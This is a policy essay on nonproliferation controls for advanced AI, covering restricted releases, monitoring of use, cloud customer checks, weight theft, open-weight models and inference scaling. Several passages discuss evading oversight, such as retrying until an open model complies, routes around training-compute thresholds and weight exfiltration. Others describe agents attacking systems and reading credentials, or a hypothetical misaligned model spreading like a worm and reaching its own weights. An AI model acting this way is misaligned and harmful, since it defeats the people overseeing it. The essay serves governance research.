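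Some evidence suggests that stronger safeguards on stronger models limit the damage. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. A researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu used only two of the company's weakest models, because the classifiers on better ones reliably block such work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable was available to the public only from June, so people had less time to misuse it and Anthropic had less time to notice.

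### Releasing a model to some people first

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, is the best-known case of a developer restricting a model to chosen users. It began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, which were supposed to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers had a comparable model. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

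Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June, and announces about 150 further participants. This is a large benefit for two months of restricted access, though finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. Kapoor and Narayanan call the project important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies often lack the staff to defend themselves even when the tools exist.

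Anthropic has since made restricted access permanent for some uses. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two verification programs, one for security teams and one for life scientists, through which organizations can apply for abilities that the public doesn't get. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, the public version, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6%, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, so its extra safeguards reduced its performance very little there, though they would probably affect a virologist's work more.

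Vetting users addresses a problem that classifiers can't solve alone. Anthropic describes two research programs that used Claude to study or redesign toxins, apparently for medicine, with methods that could also produce harmful compounds. The biology classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. Blocking it would also have blocked people developing painkillers. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

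This gives a private company considerable power to decide which laboratories can do the best research. Governments have so far intervened only occasionally. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations after the US government lifted export controls on the model, which shows that a state can also use its trade laws to decide who has access. In both cases, a rejected laboratory has no obvious independent body to appeal to.

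### Which users the controls can stop

Ansari previously assessed controls on hardware and has now applied the same method to 20 controls on use. Six produce information, such as how many tokens each customer consumes. Seven help others check such information, and seven restrict what a system does, for instance by filtering its answers or limiting the tools it can use. Ansari found that at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology in production for 15 of the 20. Two more need perhaps two or three years of work, and another two need five to ten. The last, overseeing use by measuring the electricity each query consumes, is speculative.

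Commercial availability is a fairly low standard. Reports on a model's dangerous capabilities meet it even though no provider offers independent or cryptographic proof that they are accurate. Companies can also withdraw products. Part of the evidence for this control was an OpenAI evaluation service that the company planned to shut down on November 30, 2026. A government that wanted to rely on these technologies would have to require companies to keep them running.

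Ansari therefore asked a second question about each control, which was whom it could stop. The ratings distinguish adversaries by their resources and by their role. A user sends requests to somebody else's service, while a deployer runs the service. The number of controls that Ansari considers adequate falls quickly as the adversary becomes more capable:

| Adversary's resources | Adequate against a user | Adequate against a deployer |
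|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High, such as a state | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Nearly all the controls depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. A state with the model on its own machines can leave out the filters, logs and limits. Ansari rates only three controls as even partly effective against such a state: cryptographic signatures on a model's use of tools, secure hardware that attests to what it has run, and limits on the number of requests. The rating for request limits seems generous. Ansari reasons that a deployer must go through a platform with quotas to reach commercial scale, but a state that wants the model for its own intelligence service does not need to sell anything.

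These ratings are one expert's judgment. As a check, a second person independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen controls, agreed with Ansari on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Here it was 0.74 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they didn't, but seven cases are too few for either figure to mean much.

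The second rater disagreed with Ansari about the signatures on tool use, which Ansari considers the most robust control of all, and about the monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Ansari counts both among the 15 controls with a commercial basis. If the second rater is right, the number is 13, which is still most of the list, so the general finding that companies already have much of the technology seems secure. The ratings against different adversaries matter more for policy, but the second rater did not check them.

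### What cloud companies can check

Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented chips sends no requests to the model's developer, so the cloud company may be the only business able to know what this person is doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving cloud companies legal duties like those of banks and airlines, which must verify customers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse service.

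Such checks would link a large computation to a real person or company, which would help investigators after an incident and make it harder to operate anonymously. Cloud companies could also refuse chips to a developer without a required license, or shut down a system that was clearly out of control. Heim and colleagues think a company's existing records would probably show whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computation the job takes, without anyone reading the customer's data.

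That restraint protects customers but limits what the checks can find. A cloud company that sees only the type and size of a job can't distinguish a chatbot that defrauds people from one that books hotel rooms. Heim and colleagues concentrate on workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more, but the sixteen H100s discussed earlier could support thousands of conversations. Customer checks are therefore much better at finding an undeclared training run or a very large deployment than at catching an ordinary criminal.

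The checks are also harder to apply to use than to training. Ansari points out that a training customer is typically large, identifiable and committed to a long job, while requests to a finished model arrive in enormous numbers and often come from other programs. The customer, the cloud company and the data center may each be in a different country, so it isn't always clear whose rules apply. If only some countries required checks, customers who wanted to avoid them could rent chips in the others.

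The United States had begun to introduce such a system with Executive Order 14110, which directed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers, but the order's revocation in 2025 removed the basis for their plan. They also wanted companies that own data centers to count their internal AI projects as customers. Otherwise the largest developers, several of which are cloud companies or close partners of one, could avoid the rules by using their own data centers.

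### The cost to privacy

Monitoring queries affects far more people than inspecting training. By mid-2025 developers had trained at most about 100 models above the limit in MIRI's draft, while O'Leary wrote that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products. The volume of queries can also be large, and Anthropic received nearly 3 million exchanges in a day from a single distillation campaign. Someone who monitors queries may see users' illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, whereas a training inspector sees a company's trade secrets.

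Even very accurate screening at this scale would expose many innocent people's conversations to reviewers. If 200 million people each had one conversation a day and the system wrongly flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would have to read 20,000 harmless conversations every day. A company can reduce that number by flagging only the clearest cases, but it will then miss more of the dangerous ones. OpenAI faced this choice over Tumbler Ridge, and people who remember the attack will probably want companies to flag more conversations.

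Screening intrudes less when it looks for something specific. Hash-matching can recognize a known image of child abuse without anyone reading the conversations of users who have no such image. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Its police referrals over threats of violence are far fewer. They also need much more context, because there is no list of hashes for conversations that precede a shooting.

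Governments also ask for these records. In the same six months, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other information about them and 28 emergency requests. These are small numbers for a service of its size, but a law that required companies to keep records longer would give governments more to ask for, including governments with little respect for their critics. Ansari considers monitoring individual queries legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and thinks it is unresolved whether existing privacy laws permit as much monitoring as effective enforcement would need.

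Measures against misuse also burden users whose conversations nobody reads. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes new rules under which ChatGPT will give fewer details about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. A historian will get a worse answer because the service can't distinguish historians from people who want to copy an attack.

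Several proposals would let companies check use while seeing less of it. The simplest is to record only who used how much computation, as Heim and colleagues suggest for cloud companies. This keeps all content private but can't detect a dangerous question. A more ambitious proposal uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. It can produce a signed statement of which program ran inside it. A classifier could in principle examine a conversation there and release only its verdict. Ansari reports that the hardware exists but that none of the four providers offered it for ordinary requests to their leading models. Ansari expects that they could within two or three years if a regulator required it.

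Zero-knowledge proofs allow a company to prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the question or the model's weights. Producing such proofs for a leading model still takes far too much computation to be practical, and they would not show whether the question was dangerous.

Anthropic plans a more conventional compromise for businesses. It normally keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days to look for misuse. Under a planned system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the records would stay in the customer's own storage, where automated monitoring would check them. Anthropic had not yet introduced the system when it released Mythos 5.2, and it let some vetted security customers keep their existing agreements that it would retain no records. For those customers, Anthropic relies mainly on its vetting. Monitoring in the customer's storage would restore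 some oversight, but someone would still have to decide how to respond to an alarm. A reviewer who can't read the conversation would have to trust the classifier or ask for an explanation from the customer, who may have caused the alarm.

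## What changes when weights are published or stolen

Controls on access and queries stop working once someone who won't cooperate has the weights. Even a danger that appears only in use can be a reason to control training, because there may be no reliable way to control who uses the model afterward.

### Why rules on use may not be enough

Most industries have rules about how people sell and use their products, and Sastry and colleagues expect AI to have them too. But they argue that these rules could not prevent the most severe harms by themselves, partly because regulators would miss many deployments and partly because even a small deployment might do enormous harm.

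A regulator can't enforce a rule against a copy it doesn't know about. Copies are easy to hide, since a finished model needs few chips to run and people can often compress it to fit weaker hardware. Anyone who has the weights can also share them online at almost no cost. Even if a developer keeps its weights private, a hacker or dishonest employee may steal them. The likely thieves include criminal groups and hostile states, which are hard to monitor and have little fear of legal penalties.

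When regulators can't find every copy of a model, watching only the largest deployments and the most sensitive ones, such as a model connected to a power grid, may not be enough, because harm might not grow with the scale of use. Sastry and colleagues give examples. A single session could produce the design of a new pathogen, which people could then share without the model. One copy could write a computer virus that spreads across the internet. A future model with unintended goals might hack its way from machine to machine like a worm, possibly starting on the developer's own systems, where it may be able to reach its own weights.

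Rules on use are inadequate because copies of a model can be hidden and a single copy could do great harm. Hidden copies would be tolerable if each could do only a little harm, as with pirated films. A model that could do great harm from one machine would be less worrying if every copy were in a known place and someone were monitoring it.

Even so, the argument supports control of training only if developers can't keep weights from spreading. If the weights never leave a secure data center, there are no hidden copies to find, and a government could concentrate on the developer and its customers. The need to control training therefore depends on how well other measures can confine a finished model.

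### A risk that lasts as long as the weights

A model's weights can still be stolen long after its developer has withdrawn it from use, and METR warns that merely storing a powerful model's weights could be an unacceptable security threat.

Even a small annual risk of theft adds up over time and across developers. If a developer has a 5% chance each year of having a particular model's weights stolen, the chance of a theft within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If five developers hold comparable models and face the same risk independently, the chance that at least one has its weights stolen in those ten years is about 92%. The 5% is invented, but the calculation shows why security that seems adequate for one company in one year may not be adequate for nonproliferation.

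A stolen model also loses value over time. Once anyone can download equally capable weights, a thief gains little by stealing the older ones. Theft matters most while a model is well ahead of anything public, which is also when the developer has the strongest commercial reason to keep its weights secret.

METR recommends that developers secure their existing weights before building more powerful models, and avoid building models their safeguards can't handle. It also notes that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection. Such secrecy conflicts with the case for telling governments about internal models early. Bills that would let officials demand the weights themselves sharpen this conflict, because each copy the government holds would also need protection.

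### Weights compared with enriched uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare AI training with uranium enrichment. In their analogy, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data center to an enrichment plant, and a trained model to enriched uranium. Inspectors track who produces nuclear material and where it goes. They pay special attention to enrichment capacity because it determines a country's "breakout time", the minimum time needed to enrich enough uranium for one weapon.

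Chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, restricts trade in goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. But chips aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports can't find them.

The analogy with enriched uranium fails after training. If someone steals part of a uranium stock, an inspector can measure the stock and find that some is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. The copy is also small. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit on a portable drive, and an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second could transfer them in a little over six hours.

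Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't have to repeat the expensive step of training it. Information about nuclear weapon design is different, because most people who have it still can't build a weapon without the material. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights and consider it a serious threat to any nonproliferation regime based on computation. Limits on chips can reduce the number of organizations able to train a dangerous model, but they can't stop a finished model from spreading.

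### Controls between training and use

A developer can make theft harder by keeping few copies of the weights, giving few people access to them and limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. At a limit of one megabit per second, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 260 days. A limit that strict suits machines that store or train a model better than those that send answers to millions of customers.

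These defenses have to work against the model itself too. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also read credentials stored in OpenAI's own systems. Reading credentials is much easier than moving terabytes of weights, but attackers often use stolen credentials to reach better protected files.

Security can't help if the developer publishes the weights. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse certain requests, which is weak. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, when the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, testers only had to retry a few times to get it to comply.

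Limiting publication would also have drawbacks. Hospitals and law firms can run an open-weight model without sending anyone their data, and nobody else can change or discontinue their copy. Some safety research also requires weights. Researchers could look for reward-seeking in Olmo 3 because its developer had published several checkpoints. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems able to stop one such attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

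A developer can instead publish a model with some abilities reduced. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3's successor. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says the company was unusually frank for a product launch about how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. Moonshot was addressing a danger of use during training, the last stage at which it could do anything about it. Restoring a missing skill should be harder than removing a refusal, because a user has to teach the model something. It may not be very hard, though, since Sastry and colleagues note that cheap further training can make a model less safe. Defenders also lose the use of the skill for testing their own systems.

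A developer can also delay publishing the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. In between, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model and found it significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the most recent leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Eleven days is a short time for such tests, but a bad result would still have come before publication, which is irreversible. Moonshot would then have decided whether to publish anyway.

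The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain leading models, but The Next Web reports that so far it doesn't cover open ones. Focusing on closed models makes some sense, because they are more capable and new dangers usually appear in them first. But the developer of a closed model can correct a mistake after release, while nobody can recall an open model. If reviewers have time to examine only one model carefully before release, there is a strong case for choosing an open one.

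### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of keeping a model's weights private depends on how soon people can download something as good. In the latest measurement, from December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this gap by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on a general index of ability. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so the gap had grown to 93 days by December 3.

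Other estimates vary with the test and the model. The research group Epoch AI lists several of its own in *Open-weight models*, including an average gap in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. CAISI found a gap of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. For nonproliferation, the gap in a particular dangerous ability matters more than the general one. The most recent figure for cyberattacks is six to seven months, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

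| Measured by | Ability and open model | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General, average of the best open models since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Barry | Cyberattack, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI | Cyberattack, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4–7 months |

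AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests open models were catching up. It cautioned that this trend didn't predict whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large advances in April.

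Public benchmarks probably understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a test they have seen, or accidentally train it on the answers, so the private results are likely more reliable.

Defenders given early access may also have more time than these figures suggest. Raschka counts from a closed model's public release and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Project Glasswing's partners began using Mythos Preview in April, two months before the public could use Fable 5.

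### Replies from supporters of resilience

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan conclude from the short gap that nonproliferation can't achieve much. Nuclear controls took a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They were partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get around. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent obstacle in AI, where the main techniques are well known.

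They also expect controls to become more intrusive. To hold back a dangerous ability for years, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable closed ones, and perhaps license each release or limit where researchers could travel. They compare this with the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations reversed most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. A regime that relies on a single obstacle is also brittle, because a breakthrough that made training much cheaper would do more harm to countries that had neglected their other defenses.

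Kapoor and Narayanan instead propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Software became safer as a result, because defenders could also use these programs, often with better access to the systems they were testing. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds able to shut down major websites for a time.

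The claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is too strong for the training of leading models, which still requires enormous numbers of chips. The gap between the leading models and the best open ones is also short partly because a few companies choose to publish strong models, which most criminals could not train themselves. If only American companies had published weights, the best open model in Raschka's comparison on December 3 would have been Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind instead of 93. But the best open models are Chinese, and a government can only restrict companies in its own territory, so an American ban on publication would have left the gap at 93 days.

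In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner separates two aims that need different controls. What she calls a frontier target concerns whichever models are most capable at the time, while a fixed-capability target concerns a specific ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Training the best model costs more each year, so the frontier stays visible, but the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

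Misuse by terrorists depends on a fixed level of capability, so Toner thinks governments can't prevent it indefinitely by limiting access. They can use what Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", the time between when a dangerous ability becomes foreseeable and when it becomes widely available. Power companies could use that time to improve their security, for example, and health authorities could stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines. Toner supports better forecasts, which would make the buffer start earlier, and limited measures to slow the spread of models, which would make it end later. Those measures include delays before developers release open equivalents of the best models.

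This is closer to the case for controlling computation than it first appears. Sastry and colleagues suggest that such controls may delay people's access to an ability rather than prevent it, and that society would need to use the time to prepare. They would reserve preventive controls for harms too large to compensate afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders a head start. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much intrusion a few extra months would justify.

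The months-long buffer may not be enough. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. The fixes were already public and showed where the flaws were. Finding a flaw during the buffer is therefore only part of the work, because an attacker can use the time between a fix's publication and its installation. A browser can update itself in days, but a hospital with old equipment may need years, and new vaccines can also take years.

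Resilience also has a political weakness. It requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of local organizations to spend money and cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this problem and doubt that the US government currently does this well. Restricting a few companies is easier. Society may therefore adapt little during a delay, in which case the delay only postpones the harm.

### Whether the replies work for misalignment

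These replies concern misuse, and Toner says the argument about adaptation doesn't cover an AI takeover. Humans have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools, but no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

The three-month gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare when the danger comes from people who get the ability later. If the leading model itself is misaligned, the danger begins with its developer, and the gap doesn't help because the model already exists. Defenders would have to start preparing before training, based on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

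Some kinds of resilience would still help. A well-maintained server is harder for both people and models to break into, and a laboratory that screens orders for dangerous DNA can refuse one no matter who placed it. Such measures would probably have reduced the harm from the 2026 intrusions. They are less reassuring against the kind of model MIRI fears, which could plan around defenses designed for weaker opponents.

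Toner's strategy also includes giving defenders the best AI models early, so they can build the models into security software. This assumes that the models are trustworthy. A misaligned model would gain access to the hospitals and power grids that the software protects. Early access for defenders is among the most useful things a developer can offer against misuse, but it could increase the danger from misalignment unless the developer has good evidence about how the model behaves.

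The objection that controls weaken over time applies less to the most capable model, at least initially, because training it takes so many chips that governments can realistically monitor them. Toner considers export controls useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement but much more realistic for limiting who can build the largest clusters. Toner also sees promise in chip features that might help verify an agreement between the United States and China, though they need much more technical work.

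This advantage doesn't last if some level of capability is too dangerous for anyone to create. As training becomes more efficient, smaller clusters can reach that level, so controls have to cover a fixed level of capability instead of a moving frontier. To account for this, MIRI's draft agreement sets low thresholds and restricts research, the kind of escalation Kapoor and Narayanan predict. A halt would still give researchers time to work out how to give models reliable goals and test for them. But it would have to last until they succeeded, and nobody knows how long that would take.

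Publishing weights also affects the risk from misalignment. Outside researchers can examine open weights for unwanted tendencies, which they can rarely do with a closed model. But if they find one, the developer can correct only its own copy and ask other people to replace theirs. Harmful actions by those other copies would also be harder to discover. Anthropic found one of its break-ins seven months late by searching its own records, and no company has records of what a downloaded model does on other people's machines.

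## Capability added by computation after training

Anyone running a model can improve its results on many tasks, without changing its weights, by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. A training-compute threshold doesn't count this computation, and safety testers can miss its effects if they give the model little time for each task.

While developers were improving their models by enlarging pre-training, regulators could mostly ignore capability added by computation after training. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, enlarging pre-training takes scarce chips and energy, which governments can track, and "scaling laws" relating computation to performance gave a rough forecast of what the next model could do. Then, in September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Its score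 on a hard mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning and with more inference on each question.

Inference scaling means using more computation each time a model runs to improve its results. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference at deployment, which answers a user's request, from inference during training, which produces answers that the developer then uses to train models. Extra inference at deployment weakens controls on training, while extra inference during training makes the developer's own facilities matter more.

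### Why more inference helps, and where it stops helping

A model can use extra computation to extend, check and correct one line of reasoning, or to make many separate attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls the first sequential scaling and the second parallel scaling.

Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 1% of its attempts, and a program can recognize a correct solution. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 it is over 99%. But if nothing can check the answers, the user has to choose among them some other way, perhaps by taking the most common one. If the model usually makes the same mistake, more attempts make the user more likely to choose that mistake.

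This is one reason gains level off, and it helps explain why Ord expects inference scaling to help most in fields such as mathematics and programming. Inference scaling probably also helps a cyberattacker more than someone designing a pathogen, because software can test whether an exploit works, while only laboratory work can show whether a virus spreads more easily. Longer reasoning could still improve a biological plan.

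### What ten thousand times more inference is worth

Ord reports that using ten times more inference on a task can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. In general,

equivalent training FLOP = training FLOP × *m*ᵏ

where *m* is the multiple of inference and *k* is between about 0.5 and 1. Using 10,000 times more inference means four successive tenfold increases. At the lower rate these are worth 3⁴, or 81 times more training, and at the higher rate 10⁴, or 10,000 times more. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would then perform like one trained with somewhere between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ FLOP, provided the gains don't level off first. Ord's own example, 10²⁷, is inside this range. Even the bottom of the range is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

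The exchange rate comes from a 2023 estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI, made before reasoning models existed. They offered it only as a rule of thumb. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes them as saying that techniques and subjects varied too much for precise numbers.

A newer measurement comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a MIRI fellowship project that doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views. The project compares published results on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The project describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Both factors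 fall within the 2023 range.

| Extra inference that replaces a tenfold increase in training | *k* | What 10,000 times more inference makes of a 10²⁴ FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times (2023 estimate, high end) | 1 | 10²⁸ |
| 14 times (Ruiloba Portilla's token counts) | 0.86 | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 25 times (Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate) | 0.71 | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 times (2023 estimate, low end) | 0.5 | 10²⁶, or 8 × 10²⁵ with Ord's rounding |

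The newer rates therefore support Ord's example fairly well. His assumption that gains continue through four tenfold increases is weaker. Ord says gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* gives a similar limit for trading training against inference. If the gains stopped after a hundredfold increase, the same model would reach only 9 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

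The limit can rise, however. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more computation than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Ruiloba Portilla also found that on most tests, newer models could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. A regulator who measured a model's limit today might find it higher in a year because someone had written better software for running the same weights.

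### Consequences for chips, weights and access

As a result, legal thresholds miss some capable systems. Ord suspects that OpenAI's o3-based deep research tool outperformed what 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training alone would have produced, although it was technically below that threshold. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, warns that developers could deliberately keep a training run under the limit and make up the difference with inference. Ansari lists three other ways around a threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger one, and adding parameters to a model after its first training run.

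Large data centers also become less informative, because a company can spread inference over many sites. Ord therefore expects inspections of data centers, identity checks on cloud customers and export controls on chips to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI. These controls would still limit how widely anyone could use an amplified model. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. But a given amount of computing capacity can also run more AI agents than before. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

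Stolen or published weights are less useful to anyone without chips, at least for running a business. The sixteen H100s discussed earlier could produce at most 57,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model, or about 10 million answers of 500 tokens each day. If each answer used 10,000 times more inference, they could produce about 1,000 a day, or one every minute and a half. That would be too slow for a fraud operation that needs to write to millions of people, but it would hardly hinder someone who wants a single good plan for an attack.

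Ord makes the same distinction and concludes that inference scaling "somewhat" reduces the value of securing weights. But it may increase that value for the misuse that nonproliferation controls are mainly meant to prevent. A terrorist group needs few answers, and if extra inference can raise a weaker model to a dangerous level, more models' weights have to stay secure.

Developers that run their own models already measure tokens for billing, so they can also control use by limiting how much inference a request receives and reserving the largest amounts for customers they have vetted. Prices already restrict access somewhat, since OpenAI has charged ten times more for access to the versions that use the most inference. *The Inference Gap* recommends keeping records of models' reasoning in regulated uses, but notes that written reasoning doesn't reliably reflect how a model reached its answer.

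These limits do not apply to the developer's own staff, who can give a model far more computation than any customer would pay for. Ord sees some benefit in the high cost, because if the first systems to match human workers are more expensive than the workers, officials and safety researchers may be able to study them before they change the economy. But a developer might pay more than a human salary for a system that speeds up its AI research, so the most consequential early use could be internal.

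### Slow answers that train a faster successor

Developers can also use extra inference to improve a model permanently. In iterated distillation and amplification, a developer first uses heavy inference to get better answers than the model would normally give (amplification), then trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning (distillation). The developer then repeats the process with the new model.

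DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of strategy. Its neural network could suggest a move immediately for any position, but a search program found better moves by using the network thousands of times to explore what might follow. After each batch of 25,000 games the program played against itself, further training brought the network's immediate suggestions closer to the moves found by searching. Searching with the improved network then found even better moves.

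After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, or roughly 1,160 rounds, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. Search still added more than 2,000 points, so distillation had captured only part of the benefit of search.

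It is much less clear that language models can improve this way. Few tasks in ordinary work have the exact rules and definite winner that Go has. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a laboratory use the method successfully for language models, and thought gains might soon level off or each round might take too long. There were signs of simpler versions, such as OpenAI's reported use of many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3.

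Ruiloba Portilla found that conditions for the method are improving. Each year, developers train models that are smaller relative to their training computation, by a factor of about 0.58, which makes inference cheaper. The cost of reaching a given score on one general index has fallen by a median factor of about 73 a year, but this figure is very uncertain. Weighting the same data differently gives a factor of 27 without one outlying series and 32,000 with it. Cheap inference makes large amounts of training data affordable, but published data can't show whether any company is running the full cycle.

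If it works, distillation reverses several effects of inference at deployment. The heavy computation happens in the developer's data centers, before outsiders have access. The resulting model then performs well without it, so a thief could use the stolen weights at scale with few chips. Limiting inference after release would not remove what the model had already learned. Chip monitoring and security therefore have to cover the developer's facilities while the cycle is running.

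Ord notes that inference during training counts toward the European threshold, but oversight under the law begins only when the company puts the model on the European market. Before then, a company could greatly improve its best model without anyone outside finding out. Ord thinks companies should disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

### Where inference becomes training

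Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, already mixes training and use. It used to be a small part of training, but xAI reportedly used about as much computation for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training, or around 10²⁶ FLOP.

Distillation can make inference a much larger share of the computation. Suppose the older model writes 100 tokens of reasoning for every token that the developer keeps as training data for a successor of the same size. Generating a token takes about 2 × parameters FLOP, so each token kept takes about 200 × parameters FLOP to produce. Learning from it takes the usual 6 × parameters FLOP, which makes inference about 97% of the total.

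Whether inference used to generate training data counts as training matters for a limit such as the 10²³ FLOP that MIRI's draft allows for further training of existing models. A developer could train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion tokens before reaching that limit. If the count included the inference that produced those tokens, the total would be about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 34 times the limit. Regulators therefore have to specify which computation counts, and developers have to keep records that connect training data to the inference that produced it.

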